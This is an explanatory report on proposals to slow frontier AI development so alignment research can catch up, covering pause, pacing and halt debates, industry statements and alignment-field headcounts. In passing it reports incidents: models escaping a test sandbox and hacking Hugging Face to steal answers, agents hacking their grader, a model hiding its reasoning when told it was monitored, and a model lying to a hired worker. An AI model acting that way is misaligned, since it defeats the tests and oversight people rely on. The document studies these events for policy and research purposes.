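# Buying time for alignment research: who would do the work, where, and how plans depend on timing

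## What buying time means and what it leaves unanswered

In debates about AI safety, buying time means taking any action that delays the arrival of a dangerous level of AI capability. Most advocates want the delay for the sake of alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and on checking that they do. Examples include retraining a model that cheats on its tests and examining the model's internal computations for signs that it will cheat when it is not being monitored. Capability research makes AI systems more able, whatever their goals. The worry is that it is moving faster than alignment research and could produce superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to keep such a system to its intended goals.

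Both kinds of research need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, and a chip can't be used for both at once. Both also need access to good models. The most capable models, released or not, are called the frontier, and a handful of companies hold them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems, has made the worry more pressing. Developers often call this loop recursive self-improvement. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. If AI speeds up capability research more than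 alignment research, the gap between them widens. A delay can give people more time to close that gap, but someone still has to do the alignment research.

### Four ways to delay

A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier models. Pacing limits how fast frontier capability rises without stopping it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an early version, in which the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. A halt has no fixed end and lifts only when stated conditions hold. The signers of an October 2025 statement wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so.

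During a pause or a halt, alignment researchers study the same models throughout. Under pacing, newer models keep arriving, which gives researchers better tools and more realistic subjects, but last year's findings may no longer apply.

The remaining method, in which a company uses its lead over rivals, needs no agreement with anyone. A company's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. A developer six months ahead can pause capability research for up to six months and move its people and chips to alignment without falling behind. Two companies slowed down on their own in late 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's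 *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Whether either company was using a lead or falling behind depends on how far along its rivals were, and companies cannot see much of each other's unreleased work.

### What a year of delay contains

"Time" in this debate can mean calendar months, researcher-hours, or months spent with AI of a given ability. A delay can add a lot of one and none of another.

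In an invented case, three hundred people each work on alignment for 2,000 hours a year, and superintelligence is three years away. For the last three months before it arrives, the researchers will have AI assistants good enough to design and run a whole experiment alone. If every company freezes its models for a year starting today and then carries on as before, superintelligence comes in four years instead of three, so the field gains twelve calendar months and 600,000 researcher-hours. It gains no time with the strong assistants, because they also arrive a year late and the researchers still have them for only three months. If the companies instead waited to freeze until the assistants existed, the field would gain the same number of months and hours, but researchers would have the assistants for fifteen months instead of three.

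Hiring another 300 people for a year would also add 600,000 hours, but it would add no months, and some research needs months because its steps have to happen in sequence. For example, nobody can analyse a training run before it finishes. The benefit also depends on who has access to the assistants. If a single company with 30 alignment researchers has them and uses up a one-year lead, those 30 people get the fifteen months and the other 270 get none of it.

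Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez drew much of this distinction in 2022 under the name "end time", meaning time gained late, when the field is largest and knows most about the systems it studies. They guessed, without measurements, that a year of alignment research with AI assistants could plausibly be worth five to ten times a year of the research people were doing then. Their broader argument that time gained late is worth more has shaped much of what followed.

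### From a forum post to an open letter

In the same post, published in November 2022, Larsen and colleagues recommended that many alignment researchers stop doing alignment research and work on "buying time" instead. They wanted roughly 40 to 60% of the field to work on delay, and believed about 20% already did. They argued that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year, including the few exceptional ones, who they thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median.

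Their proposals were modest by the standards of 2026 and consisted almost entirely of persuasion. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, lists conversations with capability researchers, demonstrations of models deceiving people or seeking power, joint events and safety standards for AI companies.

Wasil reposted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name Akash (2022), as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, and readers there debated the arithmetic. One of them, Emrik, calculated total alignment work by multiplying the number of workers by their average rate of work and the time left. With 300 workers, an average researcher contributes about a three-hundredth of the whole, so someone who gives up a year of research breaks even by delaying dangerous AI by a three-hundredth of a year, or a little over a day. Another reader, Linch, was more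 skeptical, estimating that perhaps 30,000 people were advancing capabilities. Linch argued that delay runs against their interests in a way that an alignment method that took little money or effort to adopt would not, so the effort needed to gain that day of delay grows with their number.

Emrik's calculation gives the threshold a campaigner has to beat but, as Linch fairly pointed out, not how hard it is to beat. It also treats workers and time as interchangeable, which is true only of work that people can split up. Other readers worried about harm. Max Clarke thought clumsy outreach could damage relations with mainstream AI researchers, and Jan Kulveit feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one. In Larsen's own view, the strongest objection was that slowing the more cautious companies might let a less cautious one develop advanced AI first.

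The idea of delaying AI development reached a wider public in March 2023, when Elon Musk, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not sign, according to The Indian Express. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the signers were preoccupied with hypothetical future threats and ignored existing misuse of AI. The labs kept training, but by November 2025 OpenAI itself was asking whether to slow development so that people could study self-improving systems carefully, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*.

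In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signers, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Willison later gave the number of signers as 1,324.

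Their request was narrower than the one in 2023. They wrote, in the text Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world "may need the option to buy time", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. They went to Washington because a company that slows down alone risks losing to the rest, although everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together. Axios compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

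### Amodei's plan and the replies

By early September, the statements had become stronger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws said in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

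On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would clear the legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

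He also explained why he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023. He wrote that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and that the models were too weak for alignment researchers to learn much from them. He thinks an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals mostly agreed. Altman said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and Musk backed the call. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," in remarks carried by KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. A day later, Trump called the warnings a hoax, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

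David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits. Sacks was in effect telling each company to use its own lead to slow down. That is legal and needs no treaty, but it doesn't help a company whose lead is short. Having to slow down alone was the situation the July signers had asked Washington to help them out of.

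The U.S. government could already block AI models. In June, the administration had used export-control law to block two Anthropic models for some weeks because, as Garekar noted, it had no AI-specific safety law to use. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute.

Beijing objected to a different part of the plan, in which Amodei paired cooperation with continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what the cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its compute. The White House still took steps that month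 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published more specific schemes within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that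 developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the field closely, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely more than he argues for it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards for developers. The standards would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold of capability, so the proposal would pace development and could halt it at any threshold. To measure capability, they favoured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other tests. Pachocki had put the idea forward eight days earlier. He wanted developers to stay below a common limit until their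 ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

As Diario TI noted, citing the news site The Next Web, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They also did not say who would do the research needed to raise a limit, and under their scheme a limit could stay in place for as long as that research fails.

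Any successful delay leaves two questions open. The first is which people or AI systems would use the time, in what kind of institution, and with how much compute and access to which models. The second is whether their plans fit the time they get. A six-week delay is no use to a research programme that needs ten years, and a plan that relies on strong AI assistants gains little from a one-year delay that ends before those assistants exist.

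## Whether alignment research would progress during a slowdown

The case for buying time assumes that extra time will produce more alignment research, that this research will make later models safer, and that the added safety will outweigh the danger that builds up during the wait, for instance from war or engineered pandemics. In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith combines the first two assumptions when he writes that, at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, expects the easiest alignment research to bring gains early in a delay.

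That assumes researchers have useful work to do on the models they already have. In 2023 this was in serious dispute.

### Belrose's objection

Nora Belrose, who then led research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would harm alignment research. She reasoned that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers need to watch how a model behaves, try a fix and check whether it worked. They can do this only for problems that existing models have. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4, which Belrose thought people could already align fairly well, so if she was right, they would have had little left to fix. Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but she considered this a lack of robustness rather than a failure of alignment, because people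 can trick a well-meaning human assistant too.

She also doubted that anyone could stop capability research while alignment research continued. One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. She thought the objection that this was partly a gain in capability supported her view that the two are almost inseparable. She expected that governments enforcing a pause would vet safety research for its effects on capability, which would slow that research.

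Belrose's evidence came from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* treats as an unplanned pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leading theoretical group, had admitted that its efforts failed. She considered Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which a machine serves a person while unsure what that person wants, mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She granted that researchers would still do some good work in a new pause, but she expected another "winter", in which false but plausible speculations would "become entrenched as orthodoxy without empirical evidence to falsify them".

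The history is the weakest part of the argument. Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's whose review Belrose had cited, replied that he did not consider assistance games irrelevant. He pointed out that ChatGPT and its competitors behave much like the assistants in the theory, though he doubted that the theory had done much to bring them about. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought MIRI's confession of failure was partly facetious. RLHF, which Belrose counted among the field's great strides, dates from the years she called a pause. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, after trying it on video games and simulated robots.

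Zach Furman, another reader, accepted that alignment research before 2020 was less useful than what followed, but denied that a pause would bring back the old conditions. Early researchers did not know what kind of system advanced AI would be. By 2023 most people expected it to come from deep learning, and a pause would not change that expectation. Tom McGrath, who had studied the internals of the game-playing system AlphaZero, was closer to Belrose's view. He valued one year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018, because researchers finally had good models to study. Researchers would still have those models during a pause.

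### What Manheim and others replied

David Manheim's replies under Belrose's post mostly concern the kind of pause she had in mind. He accused her of attacking a straw man, a temporary pause in a few countries. He wanted governments to restrict the larger and more dangerous models immediately, as a step towards an international agreement that would allow only systems whose developers had shown them to be safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the debate, likens the agency he proposed to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would fast-track small models and minor reuses of existing ones, and closely review anything new at the frontier. On whether alignment research would stall, Manheim said only that the need for larger models was "suspect", as several people had already noted.

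Alignment research might not stall under Manheim's scheme. If stronger models still arrive after a review, researchers get new systems to test their ideas on, only less often. The frequency depends on the standard of proof, and Manheim thought the necessary standard was higher than anyone then considered feasible, so at first his system might look a lot like the pause Belrose feared. Belrose replied that governments were very unlikely to agree to it, and that she would oppose it even if they did, because of the risk of tyranny.

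Others answered her more directly. Byrnes asked whether she really believed that researchers had nothing left to do until better models came out. His own research involved combing through data from neuroscience experiments. It did not use language models, and he could have done it in 2017. Chris Leong thought there were plenty of experiments to run on existing models. Greg Colbourn guessed that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work.

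Belrose told Leong that she expected the research to become considerably worse, though not literally to return to pure theory. This is a weaker claim than saying research would stall, and it is compatible with the first premise. A pause could let researchers get more done in total, even if they got less done per month than they would with newer models.

### What researchers can study now

Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023. He wrote in September 2026 that slowing down to work on the alignment of 2023's models felt like trying to study human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models could not act coherently as agents, and they were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, took the opposite view. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment by studying the same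 models. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Whoever was right about 2023, researchers have far more to study now. Back then, a reader debating with Belrose cited a test in which a model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, but the model had needed help from the testers. McGrath suggested looking for crude, detectable deception before AI systems became good enough to hide it.

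By 2026 the bad behaviour was appearing without anyone looking for it. Amodei says that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Belrose's objection is therefore weaker, because she assumed that a freeze would leave researchers with models that needed little more alignment work, and that is hard to say of the models of 2026. But the same events also support her objection, because if governments had frozen AI at GPT-4, researchers would have spent the next three years without the models that Amodei now calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

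### How much safety the research would buy

According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he would use it for "operational excellence" at the companies, alignment with human values, interpretability, and longer testing. Some of this work is more predictable than the rest. A company that schedules three more months of testing can be fairly sure of getting them, but interpretability depends on discoveries that can't be scheduled, such as how a model's internal computations produce a lie.

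Karnofsky was pessimistic because of that second kind of work. He thought that even decades "might or might not be enough time to prepare", because security against the theft of models could take years to build and alignment needed breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. Rob Bensinger of MIRI was also pessimistic in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, where he argued for a long pause because people will have very little time to work out how to make smarter-than-human AI safe once it exists.

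The most recent version of this view is a reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think the field is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the research.

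Some of this disagreement is about how far the risk needs to fall. Suppose the risk of catastrophe were 40% and two years of research cut it to 15%. Amodei could fairly say that the time had greatly reduced the risk, and Lifland that it was still far from very small. Belrose put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2%, so by her estimate even perfect research could have lowered the risk by at most 2 percentage points.

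Amodei went further than "greatly reduce" in his November essay, where he wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz reads this as a claim that good operations and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what is coming.

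Whether alignment research would progress during a slowdown depends partly on whether findings about present models will hold for much stronger ones. Furman found it hard to believe that nothing would carry over if future AI still uses deep learning. Byrnes expected larger differences, with reinforcement learning (training by reward) far more central than it was in 2023. Rafael Harth worried that RLHF only teaches a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals. Arthur Conmy pointed out that people find an AI system's work harder to judge as the system surpasses them, so GPT-4's good behavior offers limited reassurance about stronger models.

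RLHF is decent evidence for the second premise when the gap in capability is moderate, since researchers developed the method on video games and it later improved the behaviour of far more capable systems. It doesn't show whether people will still be able to give useful feedback to a superintelligence.

### What each kind of research needs

Some of the work can be done without an AI model, by people who can do mathematics or think carefully about concepts. Carlsmith's essay is a recent example, although it deals with strategy rather than a method for training models. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the first country has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so a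 country that puts enough weight on survival should also hold back. In a true prisoner's dilemma, it would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Cooperation may therefore be easier than the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma suggests.

A pause or a halt would give theorists more time and take away nothing they need. But Belrose's worry about orthodoxy applies most to them. Readers can check Carlsmith's reasoning, but the 10% is an assumption, and another decade of theory would not show whether it is right. The longer a halt lasted, the longer mistaken assumptions about AI systems could survive. Pacing would give theorists less time, but new models would keep arriving, and some would contradict their assumptions.

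The second kind of work consists of experiments on existing models and investigations of what those models have done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, and Amodei links to it when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". This work needs the models and the records of their behaviour, and both would still be available during a pause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that researchers could keep studying today's models even if companies stopped building more powerful ones tomorrow. A pause would also give researchers time to finish a study before the model they were studying was out of date, which pacing does not guarantee.

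How much alignment research could continue during a slowdown depends largely on how governments write the rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, answering Belrose, thought that most proposals for a pause would not require approval for safety research, unless they covered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Since RLHF is a form of fine-tuning, such a rule could stop a good deal of alignment research as well as the capability research it targeted. Carlsmith likewise warns that the strictest halts may block the research they are supposed to buy time for. He adds that if AI systems are to do much of that research, the rules must also let researchers use enough compute and sufficiently capable models. Even under well-written rules, researchers would eventually run out of easier experiments during a long halt. Readers in the 2023 thread could only guess when that would happen. Larks thought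 GPT-4 and similar models offered plenty of work for the next six months or so, while Colbourn guessed five years for GPT-4 alone.

The last kind needs models stronger than the ones researchers already have. Aaron Scher, another participant in the thread, summarised Anthropic's reasons for wanting them: some dangers appear only in powerful systems, some safety methods work only with large models, and researchers have to find out whether a fix that works on one model still works on a bigger one. For example, more years of studying GPT-4 would not have shown researchers how OpenAI's model Astra behaves. 80,000 Hours reports that testers in 2026 found Astra could tell a test from real use about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the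 model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A pause would delay the next discovery of this sort. It would also give researchers time to repair their tests before a model more capable than Astra arrives, and they could do that work on Astra, since it already exists.

Pacing suits this research best because stronger models keep coming. Alignment researchers could use Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days to examine each new model before it helped build its successor. But the extra time would be short. Lifland and colleagues estimate that such a rule, in force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In their model, Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run, with its other research continuing, postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

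A halt would stop these experiments and could be very hard to end. If it lifts only when researchers have shown that a stronger model would be safe, and they need a stronger model to show that, it may never lift. In 2023, Karnofsky proposed advancing in small steps instead. The world would pause until developers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, let them go that far, and then pause again, possibly for decades in all. Carlsmith wants similar restraints, which would continue to apply at each new level of capability and which developers could realistically satisfy. Both approaches would let researchers test their ideas on stronger models, but each new model would be the first of its strength that anyone had tried to control.

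## The human researchers who could do the work

How much alignment research gets done during a slowdown depends first on how many researchers there are. In 2022 the usual estimate was about 300 worldwide. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates roughly 600 full-time equivalents. That figure covers technical AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment research because it includes, for example, protecting models against users who try to trick them. Another 500 or so people work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions, up from about 100 in 2022, though few work on delay itself.

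### Who employs them, and where

The count comes from a list of about 70 organisations, and the author estimated their staff numbers mostly from their websites. The largest employer listed is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical researchers. University groups have about 130 between them. The list gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Most of the others work at nonprofits and small companies, such as METR, with 31, and the interpretability company Goodfire, with 29. If everyone worked at their employer's head office, about two-fifths of the field would be in the San Francisco Bay Area and nearly a fifth in London.

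The company figures are probably far too low. Some of them come from published research agendas and papers, which miss people whose work stays inside the company. Parmy Olson made a separate estimate in her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the column's total is about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI, but it isn't clear what work qualifies as safety.

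Replacing the list's numbers with Olson's figure for the same companies raises the world total from about 600 to about 890. The list also appears to undercount other groups. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the center had about 18 technical staff, where the list has 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical field has also grown by about 21% a year since 2010. About 1,000 people is a reasonable but rough guess for the end of 2026.

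### The headcount argument

In the 2022 forum debate, Linch estimated that capability researchers outnumbered alignment researchers by a hundred to one. Linch concluded that buying time was, naively, a hundred times less efficient than doing alignment research, but suspected that the argument was missing something. One extra alignment researcher raises the field's output by 1/300, while a campaigner who cancels out one capability researcher's work lowers capability output by only 1/30,000. By this reasoning, people who want as much alignment research as possible done before dangerous AI arrives should campaign only if they are about a hundred times better at campaigning than at research.

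Emrik replied that the number of capability researchers cancels out, because having more of them makes alignment research less likely to succeed in time and also makes campaigning less likely to succeed. That is a fair point about the value of a day of delay, but it leaves out how much capability work must be prevented to gain that day. Delaying 30,000 people by one three-hundredth of a year, Emrik's break-even figure, is equivalent to cancelling a year's work by 100 of them, which matches Linch's figure of a hundred.

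The figure of a hundred therefore depends on the campaigner's approach. Another reader guessed that only 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 were really advancing capabilities. The ratio is the same, but the other 270 alignment researchers would each have only about eleven capabilities researchers to influence. Emrik also thought that adding alignment researchers brings steeply diminishing returns, whereas a day of delay becomes more valuable as the field grows.

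A more serious problem is that slowing capability research doesn't require persuading researchers one at a time. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that agreement among fewer than ten people could slow AI down. They would be company chiefs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. When Anthropic delayed its training run, it did not have to persuade each engineer. For decisions like that, the 30,000 hardly matter, and the hard part is persuading a few people who have strong reasons to refuse. Irving said in June 2026 that no company chief wanted to hear the case for slowing down unilaterally, although OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training a few months later.

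If campaigners do have to persuade people one at a time, current numbers make the task look less hopeless than it did in 2022. The table shows how many capability researchers a campaigner would have to offset to match one alignment researcher, and how much delay would make up for a year of lost research.

| Numbers used | Alignment researchers | People advancing capabilities | Ratio | Break-even delay |
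|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linch's, 2022 | 300 | 30,000 | 100 | 29 hours |
| 2025 count, with Linch's 30,000 | 600 | 30,000 | 50 | 15 hours |
| 2025 count adjusted with Olson's figures, and the other staff of Olson's four companies | 890 | 10,600 | 12 | 10 hours |

The last row is too favourable to campaigners. Its count of 10,600 people includes lawyers and salespeople but leaves out Meta, the Chinese companies and all universities. But the ratio would return to 100 only if about 89,000 people were advancing capabilities. The break-even delay is more reliable because it depends only on the size of the alignment field, and that delay has fallen by half or more since 2022. Headcounts of any kind are also becoming a poorer measure of capability research as AI systems do more of it.

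Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, commented on *Ways to buy time* that he thought very few people could do this sort of campaigning well. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument that he didn't consider clearly flawed. Many had no good answer when he asked why a bigger version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wouldn't do what its users wanted, as the existing one mostly did. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass his test. He expected weak arguments to spread if there were hundreds of campaigners, and thought that outreach on that scale would probably do more harm than good. For the proposals he liked, such as safety standards, he advised joining a safety team at an AI company. JanB replied that people can do good alignment research without being able to argue for the whole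 field, and could learn to make the case in one to three months, but Shah doubted that many would try.

Events in September 2026 partly support Shah's view that who speaks matters more than how many people speak. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which affected opinion so much that Zvi Mowshowitz called it the tipping point in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Coxon's job had been training new models, so he was one of the people Linch had counted on the other side. His resignation may have done more for delay than a hundred average campaigners, which shows how badly an average can describe this work. But he resigned two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and the same resignation in 2022 would probably have attracted much less attention.

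### Whether capability researchers could switch

Capability researchers could also help by switching to alignment research. If a tenth of the 10,600 other staff at Olson's four companies did so, the field would roughly double.

A slowdown would not automatically free these researchers for alignment work. Under pacing, most would continue in their present jobs. Under a pause, they would still have plenty of commercial work, because companies have only begun to learn what existing models are good for. Irving calls this a "product overhang" and thinks it could keep the economy growing for years without new models. He would like companies to use even a pause of a few months to shift resources from capabilities to safety, but somebody would have to make them do it or pay for it.

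Many of the skills would transfer. Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning know how to set up tasks and graders, and they are well placed to find out why a model learned to cheat. People who run large training jobs can run large safety experiments. Security specialists are in demand too, since nearly half of the jobs that AI companies advertised on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills. Some new organisations are recruiting from more distant fields. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields who want to define safety precisely enough to analyse a system's guarantees before anyone uses it. Joe Carlsmith studied the big strategic questions about AI for a funder, then took a job helping to design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*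 (2025).

Judgement about results is harder to carry over from capabilities research to alignment. Irving points out that when a capability experiment produces a weak model, its developers notice and try again, whereas a bad enough alignment failure might be irreversible. A model that has learned to hide its cheating may also score better than one that cheats openly. Researchers who have spent ten years improving scores would have to learn when to distrust them, and would probably learn fastest from someone who already knows.

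The field is short of experienced researchers. Fellowships, the usual way in, will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than twice as many people as the whole field employs. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but weaker programmes may do worse, and the field could hardly absorb 80% of this year's graduates. Employers want people who can work with little supervision, because they have too few experienced researchers to supervise others. Research managers are especially hard to find.

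This is partly encouraging for retraining, because a capability researcher with ten years' experience may already know how to plan experiments and run a team, while the average fellow is a junior researcher who needs a mentor. Good research managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, so an experienced team leader from capability research could fill one of the field's worst gaps after learning alignment.

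Training time still limits what a short slowdown can gain. Suppose there are 900 alignment researchers, and 300 of them can each supervise three newcomers at a time for six months, about the length of a longer fellowship. During a one-year slowdown, the field could train 1,800 people. The first 900 would work for half the year, adding 450 researcher-years, and the second 900 would finish training just as the slowdown ended. If supervising took a third of the supervisors' time, it would take 100 researcher-years away from research. The net gain would be 350 researcher-years, about two-fifths more than the usual 900. In a second year, if training stopped, the field could do three times its usual work. These numbers are invented, and they are generous because they assume that newcomers end up as good as their teachers. Even so, most of the benefit comes after the first year, and a six-month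 pause would end just as the first group finished training.

Companies could avoid some of the delay by starting to train newcomers before a slowdown begins. They could also give newcomers work that needs little new judgement, such as building test environments, securing model weights or rerunning other people's experiments.

### What the field's leaders say it lacks

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Respondents could choose up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United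 States.

That looks odd from people so worried about AI, but the memos they wrote for the meeting suggest an explanation. They broadly agreed that the field is short of talent, not money. If so, more funding for technical research would mostly lead more employers to bid for the same people. One respondent thought it much more important to attract experienced people who could found and lead organisations than to bring in more juniors, and complained that most fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies.

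The survey is weak evidence about the field. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook and had given them memos that favoured some priorities. The organisers replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. The answers also predate the summer's incidents and statements. But the shortage of senior people also shows up in hiring, and that evidence doesn't depend on who was invited to a meeting.

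### Leaving the companies or staying

With so few experienced researchers, it matters a great deal who employs them. On 8 October 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He acknowledged that staff at the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that their safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He asked his readers to consider whether they wanted to be part of the race.

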